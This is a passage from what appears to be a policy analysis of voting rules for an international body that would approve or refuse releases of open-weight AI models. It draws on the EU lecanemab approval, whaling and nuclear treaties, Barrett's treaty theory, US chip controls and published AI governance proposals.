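Governments then disagreed as well, voting twice without a qualified majority, and after the second vote the decision went back to the Commission, according to Alzheimer Europe's *After Appeal Committee “no opinion” on lecanemab* (2025). Similar votes on modified maize had left an application undecided for years, but the Commission authorised lecanemab within eight days of the second vote. The Commission had discretion in both cases, but patients were asking for the drug, while few consumers were asking for the maize.

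An AI body could use parts of this procedure, such as new lead assessors for a second review and published dissents. It could not copy the compromise that got lecanemab approved, because scans, restricted access and patient registries all depend on control after approval. For open weights, every condition would have to take effect before publication. For example, the body could approve a smaller version of the model or ask the developer to retrain it without the most dangerous material.

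### Who gets a seat, and how many votes?

The drug committee gives each EU country one vote regardless of size, but the later political vote also takes population into account. Weitzman suggested voting weights in proportion to population. China and India have more than a third of the world's people, so under his three-quarters rule they could jointly block any increase. The United States, with about 4%, would have little influence and would presumably refuse such a system.

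Extra votes for the most powerful states make decisions worse if all the regulators are equally accurate. Suppose the United States and China each have three votes in the earlier five-member example, and the others have one each. If a release needs five of the nine votes, the body approves 1.5% of dangerous models and 93% of safe ones. With one vote each and a threshold of three, it approves 0.9% and 94%. The weighted body does worse because it relies more heavily on two members' judgements.

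Voting weights can also create a veto. If the same body requires seven of nine votes, no release can pass unless both the United States and China approve. This is the limited veto calculated earlier, under which 63% of safe models pass. Leaving the word "veto" out of the agreement might help negotiators persuade smaller states to sign, though those states would still be accepting one.

If only governments hold seats on a joint body, some people affected by its decisions have no vote. Two patient groups, the European Patients' Forum and EURORDIS, complained in their *Call to protect and strengthen meaningful patient involvement in EMA decision-making* that governments were dropping or weakening a Commission proposal to give patients four voting representatives on the drug committee. An AI body might have similar reasons to include hospital security teams or researchers who work with open models.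 People who would lose from a refusal could counter any tendency of officials to refuse too readily, though they would also bring their own interests.

### Separate the test results from the political choice

The EU asks scientists for an opinion before it asks governments for a decision, which helps separate disputes about facts from disputes about interests. An AI body could have a technical committee decide what a model can do, using a moderate voting threshold, and then have governments decide by supermajority whether those capabilities are acceptable. A government that opposed a release for commercial reasons would find it harder to present its objection as a technical one.

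The lecanemab case shows the limits of such a separation. The scientists agreed on most of the measurements but split over whether the benefit was worth the risk, which is partly a value judgement. An AI committee could limit itself to factual questions, such as whether a model gives a novice substantial help with making a pathogen, but its members would still argue about what counts as substantial.

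Separating the questions doesn't create independent evidence either. Every member of the drug committee has a national team, but the whole committee relies heavily on two lead assessments and the company's own trial. Members of an AI committee could share errors for the same reason unless the committee paid for separately designed evaluations.

### A deadline works only with a default

When CoCom's 18-day deadline passed, members got more time. An AI body would need a default outcome instead, so its members must agree in advance whether failing to respond by the deadline counts as approval or objection.

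This example uses the same five regulators, requires three yes votes for release, and gives each regulator a 20% chance of missing the deadline for reasons unrelated to the model. The last column again sets the benefit of one safe release at 1 and β at 11.

| How the body treats silence | Dangerous models that pass | Safe models that pass | Gain per model submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes on time | 0.9% | 94% | 0.76 |
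| Silence counts as no | 0.5% | 75% | 0.63 |
| A majority of votes cast decides | 1.1% | 87% | 0.67 |
| Silence counts as yes | 14% | 97% | −0.51 |

Treating silence as consent is by far the most dangerous choice, because if two of five members don't vote, a developer needs only one actual approval. Treating it as refusal is safer, but a member can then block a release without explaining itself by not finishing its tests. Counting only the votes cast does slightly better than treating silence as refusal on these figures, and it forces opponents to vote no openly. It needs a quorum, or one member could decide alone when the others were late.

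If there is no quorum by the deadline, the release should probably stay blocked until the next meeting, because rival countries would have no equivalent of the European Commission to settle the matter.

### Is a joint body too slow?

A 27-month wait like lecanemab's would probably make an open-weight model obsolete. If the drug works, the delay also harmed patients. *European Commission appeals board unable to reach verdict on lecanemab* (Alzheimer's Disease International, 2025) quotes the organization's head, who said that many people's disease may have advanced too far for treatment while they waited.

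The committee spent 275 of the 563 days between the application and its first opinion waiting for Eisai to answer three rounds of questions. The refusal and re-examination added 112 days, and the political stage added 152. Eisai had also asked for a faster assessment, but the committee declined because it did not consider the evidence strong enough.

An AI body could save much of this time. Developers can copy weights to every testing team on the same day, and governments could vote once instead of twice. If members reviewed a model during the hosted period suggested earlier, users would get some of the benefits during the review. The body would still need enough staff to test several models at once, and it would have to pause the deadline when a developer was slow to answer, so that developers could not use up the review time by delaying.

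### Who could capture or dominate it?

Companies have more opportunities to influence a joint body than its formal independence suggests. The European Medicines Agency had to annul a March 2024 meeting of outside experts on the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab because of an EU Court of Justice ruling about conflicts of interest, and it repeated the meeting in June. The problem would probably be worse in AI testing, because few people can evaluate the most capable models and many of them have worked for the developers.

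Re-examination also favours the applicant. Eisai could demand a second opinion after losing, but doctors who think an approval was wrong have no such right under the procedure. Since each new review gives a dangerous model another chance at approval, an AI body could limit developers to one re-examination, and only if they had changed the model or found new evidence. Even so, to capture a joint body, a developer would have to win over a majority of its members instead of finding one friendly regulator.

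Large members could dominate the body without extra votes if they did most of the testing. The United States and China have most of the leading developers and much of the expertise, so small members might end up voting on evaluations done by others. A committee can still overrule the members who know a case best, as happened to those who led the lecanemab assessment. But Washington and Beijing could have more influence than those members did, because they could offer chips, aid or access to their markets as well as reports.

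A joint body works fairly well despite rivalry between the United States and China. Suppose that China votes yes and the United States votes no on every Chinese model, whatever the tests show, and that the other three regulators vote honestly. If three of five votes are needed, 90% of safe models and 2.8% of dangerous ones still pass. If any member could veto a release, no Chinese model would pass, and if one member's approval were enough, all of them would. The result depends on the other three regulators staying independent. If each rival could count on the vote of one of them, the remaining regulator would decide every release, and 10% of dangerous models would pass.

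## Why would a country stay in the agreement?

A government that loses a vote in a joint body can leave the agreement, or opt out of the decision if the rules allow it. No court can force a sovereign state to stay. The voting rules compared so far therefore work only while members would rather accept them than leave or opt out.

### What a member gives up and what it gets back

A member gives up some models that its own developers wanted to publish. In return, the other members give up models that might have harmed it. Let *R* be the yearly value to a country of its own refused releases, *G* its yearly gain from the other members' restraint, and *P* the yearly cost of any penalty for leaving. The country stays if

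$$G + P \geq R$$

Suppose the agreement blocks two of a country's releases a year, each worth 10 to that country, and the other members' restraint is worth 12 a year to it. The country gives up 20 to get 12, so it will leave unless doing so would make it lose at least 8 a year in other ways. Only refusals that the government regrets count towards *R*, since it loses nothing when the members block a model that it also considers too dangerous.

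*G* covers only what the country would lose by leaving, so it is easy to overstate. If the other countries keep refusing dangerous models after it leaves, it still benefits from their restraint, and the penalty has to cover the full 20. If they keep up half of their restraint, the penalty has to be 14.

The voting rule changes both sides of the condition. Suppose that a country's developers finish three safe models a year, worth 10 each to that country. The other four members' developers would together publish one dangerous model a year, which would cost the country 12. With the five regulators' error rates from earlier, the terms are as follows:

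| Rule | Own refused releases (*R*) | Gain from others' restraint (*G*) | Penalty needed if their restraint ends | Penalty needed if it continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single approval | 0.01 | 7.1 | none | 0.01 |
| Three of five | 1.7 | 11.9 | none | 1.7 |
| Any-member veto | 20.2 | 12.0 | 8.2 | 20.2 |

Under single approval, a country has almost no reason to leave because membership requires almost nothing of it. It also gets less protection than under the other rules, and regulator shopping would reduce that further. A joint body that decides by three votes of five gives nearly the same protection as a veto for less than a tenth of the cost. The table leaves out the value of the vote itself, which a country loses if it leaves. A government that used its veto to win concessions might stay just to keep it.

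The terms are worse for countries that publish many models. A country that published thirty safe models a year instead of three would lose 17.4 under the three-of-five rule, and it would leave unless it lost at least 5.5 by leaving. China would be closer to this case than most members.

### Barrett's theory of treaties that nobody can enforce

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) asked how much a treaty can achieve if its members obey it only while it suits them. FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, published a worked version of one of his models, which is about pollution.

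The model has *N* identical countries. Each unit of pollution a country cuts benefits every country by ω, and cutting *q* units costs that country *cq*²/2. A country outside the treaty considers only its own benefit and cuts ω/*c*. The *k* members consider the benefit to all members, so each cuts *k*ω/*c*. When a member leaves, it cuts less, and its only punishment is that each remaining member also cuts a little less because the group is smaller.

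A member earns

$$\frac{\omega^2}{c}\left(N - k + \frac{k^2}{2}\right)$$

and if it left, with *k* − 1 members remaining, it would earn

$$\frac{\omega^2}{c}\left(N - k + 1 + (k-1)^2 - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

A member does at least as well by staying as by leaving only if (*k* − 1)(*k* − 3) ≤ 0, so the treaty never has more than three members, regardless of the number of countries or the values of ω and *c*.

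FAO's example has ten countries, with ω = 10 and *c* = 0.25. With three members, each member earns 4,600 and each outsider 6,200. A fourth country would earn only 5,600 by joining, so it stays out. Together the ten countries earn 57,200, compared with 38,000 without a treaty and 200,000 if everyone joined, so the three-member treaty achieves about 12% of the possible gain. If all ten joined, each would earn 20,000, but a country that then left would earn 32,600. Only a penalty of at least 12,600 for leaving would keep them all in.

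The limit of three depends on these cost and benefit curves. With other curves, the number of countries in a stable agreement ranges from none to all. Barrett finds more generally that treaties achieve little when many countries share the problem, because one country leaving barely changes what the others do.

An AI agreement should be easier to hold together because few countries have developers that can train a powerful model. Barrett explains in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that patient countries that expect to keep dealing with each other can in theory sustain full cooperation by threatening to retaliate. If they can renegotiate, this result no longer holds for more than two countries. If only the United States and China could train the most capable models, the threat to answer one release with another might be enough to sustain cooperation, but a third capable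 country would weaken that threat.

He also points out that a state has to comply only with treaties it belongs to, so a penalty for breaking the rules is useless if a country can leave without one. Penalties usually hurt the countries that impose them too, so threats of larger penalties are less credible. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances solved these problems by threatening to restrict trade with non-members. The threat was credible because members would otherwise have lost production to non-members. Members also helped developing countries pay to comply, which made the threat fairer.

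### Whaling: a three-quarters vote and three ways around it

Whaling is a good test because governments that lost a vote could stay and object, leave for good, or leave and come back. The International Whaling Commission's *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946) gives each member one vote and requires three quarters of the votes cast to change the catch rules. A government that objects within 90 days is not bound by the change. An objection gives the other members another 90 days to object.

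In 1982 the commission set all commercial catch limits to zero, starting with the 1985–86 season. The vote was 25 to 7 with 5 abstentions, according to testimony to the U.S. Congress (1982). The 25 votes in favor were 78% of those cast but came from only 68% of the 37 governments, so the moratorium would have failed if abstentions had counted as votes against.

Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to the whaling moratorium, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *67th Meeting of the International Whaling Commission (IWC67)* (2018). Norway never withdrew its objection, so it hunts lawfully while remaining in the commission. It took 454 minke whales in 2018, according to the International Whaling Commission's *List of catches since the moratorium came into place*.

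Japan gave up its objection under pressure from the United States. American law required sanctions against countries that the government certified as undermining the convention, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in 1986. The United States threatened to halve Japan's fishing quota in the northern Pacific, and Japan promised in April 1985 to end commercial whaling after April 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Japan Pledges to End Whaling in 1988* (1985). But Japan then used another clause of the convention, which lets a government issue its own permits for scientific whaling. Under such permits, it took 273 minke whales in the Antarctic in 1987–88 and 866 whales in 2005–06. President Reagan imposed fishing sanctions over the scientific whaling in 1988, but Japan's quota in American waters was already zero.

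Iceland did not object to the whaling moratorium in 1982 and left the International Whaling Commission in 1992. When it tried to return with a reservation exempting it from the moratorium, the commission voted to keep it out. Iceland, Norway, Japan and several other members called that vote illegal in a statement published by Scoop (*Members Question International IWC's Future*, 2001). Iceland got back in with its reservation in 2002 and resumed commercial whaling in 2006. By leaving and returning, it gained the exemption it had missed by not objecting in time. An AI agreement could prevent this by refusing reservations from returning members, though that would risk keeping them out.

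Japan left the International Whaling Commission (IWC) on 30 June 2019. The previous September, it had proposed that the commission allow whaling of healthy stocks again, but members voted the plan down. The Government of Japan's *Statement from Japan Regarding Japan's Withdrawal from IWC* (2020) says the vote showed that countries with different views could not coexist in the commission. On leaving, Japan gave up hunting in the Antarctic and limited itself to its own waters, but some experts thought this would save it money, according to Dawn's *Japan leaves IWC to restart commercial whale hunts*. In terms of the condition for staying, Japan valued the catches it was refused, gained little from other countries' restraint, and no longer faced much of a penalty for leaving.

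The voting rule also gave Japan little hope of winning later. Lifting the moratorium takes three quarters of the votes, just as imposing it did, so slightly more than a quarter can keep it in place indefinitely. *Whaling in Japan*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, points out that the original decision promised a review by 1990. In 1994 the commission endorsed a scientific method for setting new limits but has never used it. An AI agreement could give outvoted members a reason to wait by adding a sunset clause to each refusal, like the one suggested for CoCom.

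The moratorium has still done a lot of good. Japan, Norway and Iceland killed more than 44,000 whales between 1986 and August 2024, according to *End Commercial Whaling* (2024) by the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency. That is roughly 1,150 a year, compared with nearly 70,000 a year worldwide in the 1960s, although part of the drop came from the collapse of whale stocks. A whale that Australia protects stays alive whatever Norway does elsewhere, but members that refuse to release a model protect nobody if a non-member publishes one just as capable.

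### North Korea and the right to leave

The whaling convention lets a government leave on 30 June of any year, without giving reasons, if it gives notice by 1 January of that year. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows only five of its members to have nuclear weapons, has stricter conditions for leaving. Under Article X, a member may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must describe those events and give all the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice.

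In practice, each member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty judges for itself whether events are serious enough to justify withdrawing. North Korea joined in 1985 and gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993, after international inspectors had demanded access to two suspected nuclear waste sites. It suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it ended the suspension and claimed that it needed to give only one more day of notice. Other governments disputed this, but the treaty's members never formally settled whether North Korea had left. The Security Council imposed broad sanctions only after North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

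Three months' notice would do little to protect an AI agreement. A member government could let a developer train a model, announce its departure and let the developer publish three months later, when the model would still be useful. With a year's notice, the model would probably be out of date by the time the country left. Members could also agree that models trained before a country leaves stay subject to the agreement. But a determined government could ignore either rule, as North Korea did with most of its notice period, so members would still need a penalty.

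### One capable outsider can release to everyone

In Barrett's model, outsiders benefit from the members' efforts without undoing them. But an outsider with a capable developer can undo an AI agreement's decision to withhold a model by publishing an equivalent one. So a capability becomes public if either the members or any capable outsider approves its release.

Suppose the outsiders' developers reach the same capability, and each outsider's regulator is as accurate as the five members' regulators and makes independent errors. The share of dangerous capabilities that become public is then:

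| Rule among the five members | No outsider | One outsider | Three outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single approval | 41% | 47% | 57% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 10.8% | 27.7% |
| Any-member veto | 0.001% | 10.0% | 27.1% |

If one careful country stays outside the agreement, the veto loses almost all of its advantage over a three-of-five vote, while members still bear its much greater drawbacks. A careless country outside the agreement is worse, because if it publishes models without any review, every dangerous capability that its developers reach becomes public.

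Outsiders also weaken members' reasons to stay. If outsiders publish equivalents of half the dangerous models that members refuse, the gain from restraint in the earlier example falls from 12 to 6. The penalty needed to keep members in under a veto rises from 8.2 to 14.2, although a three-of-five rule still needs no penalty if one member's departure would end the others' restraint. A developer whose release was refused may also lose users to the outsider's model. If a capable member leaves for these reasons, it becomes another outsider, and the remaining members have even less reason to stay.

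Including every state with a capable developer matters more than having many members. A country without one could stay out and do little harm, unless developers moved there to escape the rules. The whaling convention took effect only after six governments had ratified it, including five that it named. An AI agreement could likewise name the United States, China and any other state with a leading developer. No member would then have to restrict its developers while a named rival stayed out, but each named state could refuse to join until it got better terms.

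### States that build on Chinese models

Many states without leading developers depend on models from abroad. Rakuten built its AI 3.0 on DeepSeek V3 with some government funding, and the model was Japan's largest when it came out in March. The Japanese company Abeja and the developers of Singapore's national model, Sea-Lion, built on Alibaba's Qwen. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* gives these examples.

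For these countries, refusals of other countries' models matter more than refusals of their own. If China joined and the members blocked its next model, Japan would lose the base for its own next model and could not get it back by leaving. If China stayed out, Japanese developers could download the new Chinese model but might need the members' approval to publish a Japanese version of it. Unless the agreement allowed such versions through the fast route suggested earlier for models no more capable than public ones, these countries would accept the restrictions of membership for almost no benefit.

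Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that countries come to depend on a supplier's next release, which the supplier can withhold, rather than on the weights they already have. She considers this dependence shallow for now, because a ministry could retrain on an American model within months and developers in Southeast Asia deliberately use both American and Chinese base models. It could deepen if engineers, tools and adapted models accumulate around one supplier. China could then promise states early access to new models if they stay out of an agreement it dislikes, perhaps through the Shanghai-based WAICO.

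China would give up a lot by accepting refusals. Homeland Security Newswire notes that openness has helped domestic innovation and spread Chinese models abroad despite American restrictions. Open models also bring in revenue. Alibaba uses Qwen to bring customers to its cloud service, and Moonshot AI's income from selling access to its models reportedly tripled after it published Kimi K3, according to Sharma. DeepSeek has also released a model in a data format meant for the next generation of Chinese chips, so foreign users of its models might one day want the chips too.

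China would gain less from American restraint than the United States would from Chinese restraint, because the leading American developers already keep most of their best weights private. China would gain more if the agreement also stopped releases that could help criminals or terrorists in China. Without that, it would need another reason to join and stay.

### Could access to chips keep China in?

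Advanced chips are the most obvious incentive the United States could offer. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for overseas data centres that supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips. The threshold is roughly the computing power of 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The American broadcaster VOA (2026) reports that some existing operators have until 17 February 2027 to get permission and officials will decide case by case.

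The Business Times' story, from Reuters, relies on unnamed sources for the effects on two Chinese developers:

- Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November but missed that date. One source partly blamed American companies' safeguards against distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The new rule could push the release into early 2027 or later.
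- Moonshot, which rents much of its computing power abroad, usually publishes a major model every six months. It expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all overseas access, and its next flagship could slip to around the middle of 2027.

Z.ai's delay began before the rule could have had much effect, and Moonshot's is a worst-case forecast. But if the forecast is right, Moonshot would make one fewer major release a year without overseas computing power. If each release is worth 10 to China, that loss is slightly more than the 8.2 needed to keep a member from leaving the five-member veto above, even before counting other Chinese developers.

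The rule does not yet work as a penalty for leaving an agreement, because it applies to Chinese companies whatever models they publish. To give China a reason to stay, the United States would have to loosen the controls while China was a member and be ready to restore them if it left.

The threat to restore chip controls would be credible, since the United States already accepts lost chip sales for the sake of its own security. The same security concerns make a promise to loosen the controls harder to believe. Washington has also changed course before, as it did with its short-lived AI Diffusion rule, which limited chip sales to much of the world. Barrett (2008) warns in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that strong trade restrictions may lack legitimacy as well as credibility. Beijing would probably see an agreement enforced with US chip controls as an American instrument.

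Access to chips could also help keep other states in the agreement. The November rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for some American companies. Washington could exempt members of an agreement. It already has influence in these countries. In 2025, Malaysia launched an AI system that ran DeepSeek's model on Huawei chips, then retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure.

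Rented computing power is easier to withdraw than most goods, because the data centre's operator can cut off the customer. But a cutoff affects only future training, and a country could leave and publish every model it had already trained on the same day. Developers can also adapt to fewer chips. In late November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, according to the company, matches models with 2 to 3 trillion. If shortages push developers towards smaller models, any threshold based on size will miss more models.

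The leverage may not last. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that China still struggles to supply enough computing power for training, and that 2027 will be critical in showing whether its own chips can sustain long training runs. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects China to fall further behind the leading American models at first but become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. If Huawei's chips prove good enough, threatening to withhold American ones might have as little effect on China as the 1988 fishing sanctions had on Japan.

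## Which rules have been proposed for AI, and how would each treat one release?

Researchers have published several plans for international control of advanced AI, and some offer chips as the incentive to join, as Washington might do with Beijing. Few set out how members would vote on a model. Most aim to control training rather than publication. If members can stop a developer from training a dangerous model, they don't have to decide whether its weights can be released.

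The plans from 2023 and 2024 introduced many of the ideas that later plans use. Some of the thresholds and assumptions in these early plans are out of date because Chinese open-weight models have since come close to the best American ones.

### Certify the regulator or allow only one developer

In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organisation that would certify countries rather than inspect companies. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) compares it to the international bodies for aviation, shipping and money laundering. Under this system, one regulator's approval of a release would probably count for everyone, as long as that regulator had a certificate. Belfield's summary gives no rule for granting or withdrawing certificates, although that decision would be the members' main source of power.

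Certification could make single approval much safer. Suppose members certify only regulators that approve 2% of dangerous models, instead of the 10% in the earlier example. Then 2% of dangerous models would pass if each developer had to use its home regulator, and 9.6% would pass if developers could try five certified regulators in turn. Requiring approval from three of five regulators with the 10% rate would still be safer, letting through 0.9%. Members could withdraw a certificate after a bad approval, but the weights would stay public.

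In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed that a single international institution should develop all the most advanced AI. Member countries would ban every other training run above a computing threshold and make cloud providers enforce the ban. Because those runs would be banned by default, no member would have to object to stop a model. The plan has no voting rule for changing the threshold or deciding what the consortium may share. *Taking control* (2023), which proposes the same consortium, would let work go ahead once "world leaders and AI experts" had judged it safe. That could mean a majority of them or all of them.

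If a single consortium were the only developer, there would be no regulator shopping, but nobody outside it could catch its mistakes. The consortium would vet its research before sharing it even with member countries, so it would probably publish few weights. Members would instead get benefits such as medical discoveries, which would be little help to the Japanese and Singaporean developers who build their own models on downloaded ones.

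### National regulators with chips as the penalty

Belfield proposes four institutions:

- National regulators would review the most powerful models. Eventually each would act as a "release gate", authorising a model after independent tests or demanding more tests and safeguards.
- An International AI Agency would set common standards and monitor whether countries kept to them. Belfield models it on the International Atomic Energy Agency.
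- A Secure Chips Agreement would stop exports of the most advanced chips to countries that did not meet the agency's standards.
- The United States and its allies would train the most advanced models together in a joint project.

Under this plan, a high-risk model cannot be released until its home regulator authorises it, and no other country's approval is needed. Other countries can only respond afterwards, by cutting off chips to a country whose regulator is too lax. Belfield expects this threat to work because chips go out of date within months or years, so a country cannot stockpile enough of them.

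The plan fits open weights badly. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely than one that includes China, but China is the most important supplier of open-weight models. The United States also already restricts China's access to advanced chips, so it has less left to threaten China with. Belfield replies that his agreement would at least give China a way to regain access, by meeting the standards and letting others verify that it does.

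### A draft treaty with two vetoes

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose the most detailed decision rules in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects human extinction if developers use today's methods to build AI much more capable than humans at every mental task. Their draft treaty would halt progress towards such AI, possibly for decades, but they accept that governments currently lack the will to sign it.

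The main rules are:

- Members ban training runs above 10^24 operations, the threshold that Hausenloy and colleagues also suggested. They ban further training of older models above 10^23.
- A run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations needs written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. Either can refuse or require changes.
- Smaller runs need no approval.
- An Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China, decides by consensus. If the two disagree, nothing changes. Each can also veto decisions by the treaty's technical body.
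- The head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

This is an any-member veto with two voting members, so it is less severe than the veto of five. If both inspectors were as accurate as the regulators in the earlier example, 64% of safe runs and 1% of dangerous ones would go ahead. But those error rates assumed that regulators could test a finished model. Inspectors would have only the code, the data and an estimate of the computing power. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, and they use computing power as a substitute.

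The Council's default also favours governments that want looser rules. According to Scher and colleagues, the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen each year to a third of what it was the year before. If that continued for three years, a run of 10^24 operations would produce a model that would take 27 times as much computing power today. A government that wanted weaker limits could therefore get them just by blocking revisions. The treaty would restrict research into better training methods partly for this reason.

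Scher and colleagues think it is not feasible to stop people from using weights that developers have already published, but that limiting further training to 10^23 operations could prevent large changes to these models. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000, would take roughly ten weeks to reach that limit. The limit would not prevent people from removing a model's safeguards, because that takes very little money or effort, as Özcan and colleagues explain.

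### Shared standards and mutual recognition of tests

The proposals made in 2026 are more modest. In The Wire China, Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper suggested that the United States and China form a technical working group on open-weight models, which could lead to shared standards for high-risk models and perhaps to agreed red lines. They think open weights are unusually well suited to cooperation between rivals because researchers in any country can inspect a published model and check whether it meets a standard.

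That advantage comes only after publication, when it is too late to refuse the release. Both governments could use it earlier only if the developer gave them a copy in advance. Loke and Casper do not propose a vote, so each government would still decide about its own developers. They also warn that both sides may be tempted to "weaponize safety standards" against each other.

Governments discussed common tests at the United Nations in Geneva in July. Costa Rica's co-chair proposed working towards mutual recognition of testing, auditing and certification before the next meeting in 2027, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Thematic discussion 3*). Camelli and de Mooij (2026) had suggested templates for such recognition in January, in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. They also note that the UN designed these meetings for exchanging views and evidence,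 not for negotiating treaties.

Countries would have to do a lot of work even to recognise each other's tests. A speaker from Infosys, an Indian technology company, told the Geneva meeting that his firm had found it hard to match different countries' rules using AI. "Transparency", for example, requires an explainable model under one international standard but logs and other evidence under the EU's AI Act. A Japanese adviser was more hopeful. His government had compared a code of conduct from the G7 group of rich democracies with a Southeast Asian framework and found far more similarities than gaps.

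A country can recognise another's tests without recognising its approvals. Brazil could accept China's measurements of a model and still think the model too dangerous to publish. Recognition saves developers from repeating tests, but regulators that all base their votes on one country's results would share its mistakes, so the extra votes would add no protection against them.

The Straits Times reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, proposed an independent American regulator that would give AI companies a significant say in safety reviews. If this regulator reviewed foreign open-weight models, American companies that sell access to closed models would help judge their competitors.

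The proposals answer the three basic questions as follows:

| Proposal | Who decides | Approvals needed | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified countries (2023) | Probably the home regulator | Probably one | No rule in Belfield's summary |
| One multinational developer (2023) | The consortium | No rule given | Training elsewhere stays banned |
| National release gates (2024) | Home regulator | One | No release of high-risk models |
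| Draft treaty (2025) | American and Chinese inspectors, before training | Two of two | No training |
| US–China working group (2026) | Each government, for its own developers | None in common | Developer can publish |
| Mutual recognition of tests (2026) | Each government | None in common | Developer can publish |

### Mixed rules

Members could also combine the three basic rules or soften them. One combination is the EU's procedure for medicines, in which one country approves and an objection sends the case to a joint body. The examples below use the same five regulators as before.

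#### A veto that expires

A member's refusal could lapse after six months unless the model failed a new, independent test run by that member. Under this rule, about 82% of safe models would eventually pass, compared with 33% under a permanent veto. Only 0.025% of dangerous models would pass. Six in ten of the safe models released would come out six months late. The improvement depends on the second test being independent, since a regulator that repeated its first test would repeat its mistake. A government with a political motive could also keep designing tests until the model failed one.

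To prevent this, members could require any government that refuses a release to share a test that others can repeat. If no second member got the same result, the refusal would end. This has the same effect as requiring four approvals out of five, so 74% of safe models and 0.046% of dangerous ones would pass. Governments might have to share the details of the test confidentially, because publishing them could help attackers.

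#### A blocking minority

Under this rule, members count objections instead of approvals. If any two of five members can block a release and everyone votes, the result is again the same as requiring four approvals. If silence counts as consent and each member has a 20% chance of missing the deadline, the share of dangerous models that pass rises from 0.046% to 2.4%, about a fiftyfold increase. The share of safe models that pass rises only from 74% to 82%.

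#### Reverse consensus

The World Trade Organization uses this rule to settle trade disputes. If nobody appeals a panel's ruling, it takes effect unless every member, including the government that won, agrees to reject it. Under the trade system before 1995, a ruling took effect only if members accepted it by consensus, so the losing side could block it.

For open weights, a panel of three regulators could decide by majority, and its decision could stand unless all member governments rejected it. With the usual error rates, the panel would approve 90% of safe models and 2.8% of dangerous ones. Neither the US nor China could block the decision alone. The wording of the rule matters, as it does with a veto, because if a release went ahead unless every member objected, one member's approval would be enough.

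Governments also got around reverse consensus in trade. Appointing appeal judges required ordinary consensus, and the United States blocked new appointments until, in December 2019, the appeal body could no longer take cases. A government that lost could then stall a ruling by appealing. An AI agreement would have the same weakness if one member could veto appointments to the panel.

### Different rules for different levels of danger

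Members could use a lenient rule for ordinary models and a strict one for the most dangerous. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* suggests four levels of risk. Low-risk AI would need no international rules, higher-risk AI would need a licence based on common standards, and only a joint international laboratory could develop very high-risk AI. Members would prohibit AI that posed an extreme risk to humanity until adequate safeguards existed. A council would make the main political decisions.

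Özcan and colleagues apply a similar idea to open weights. They would let developers open a model only when credible evidence shows that they can reduce the risks enough. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, so refusal is the default.

Chinese experts have proposed levels too. In Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, the most concrete version comes from Chen Bing of Nankai University, who presented it at a roundtable convened by the Supreme People's Court in May:

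- Developers of basic, general-purpose technology would file a notice with the authorities.
- Strategic and frontier technology would need a security assessment and would face export controls.
- Developers would in principle not open-source core technology that affects national security, or would do so only within a tightly controlled group.

The scheme had not become law, but by late July a commentary account run by the state broadcaster was explaining it to the public. The commerce ministry's October draft also sorts models by level, but it promises automatic licences for many open releases for which Chen would require an assessment. Chen's levels would also leave every decision to China, so other countries would have no vote.

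Huang Li, another Chinese scholar, would bar developers from publishing any weights that could help someone synthesise parts of a biological or chemical weapon or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. Read literally, the second ban would cover almost every capable coding model, because finding flaws is a normal part of writing software. A list of banned abilities therefore has to state how much help a model may give.

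Sorting models into levels adds a source of error. Suppose dangerous models should need approval from three of five members, but the members wrongly send one in ten of them to the lenient route, where one approval is enough. The share of dangerous models that pass then rises from 0.9% to 4.9%. Developers would also have a reason to design models that fall just short of the stricter level. Members could reduce both problems by letting any one of them move a model to the stricter level, which delays a safe model but does not block it.

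### A hypothetical case: Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and uploaded the weights on 27 July. According to Cheung and Wang, it ranked first in blind testing by developers on a leaderboard for building websites and other user interfaces.

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that officials in Beijing could have stopped the release but did not, and infers that they did not consider the risk unacceptable. He also cites an analysis by the American and British governments that rated the offensive cyber abilities of recent leading Chinese models well below those of the best American ones. But the analysis found that K3's safeguards did not stop the model from attempting to develop cyberattacks.

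Washington had other complaints about Moonshot. The Straits Times reports that in July Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, accused the company of illegally acquiring Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips and improperly training on the answers of American models. According to the report, it is unclear how many of the chips officials believe Moonshot has.

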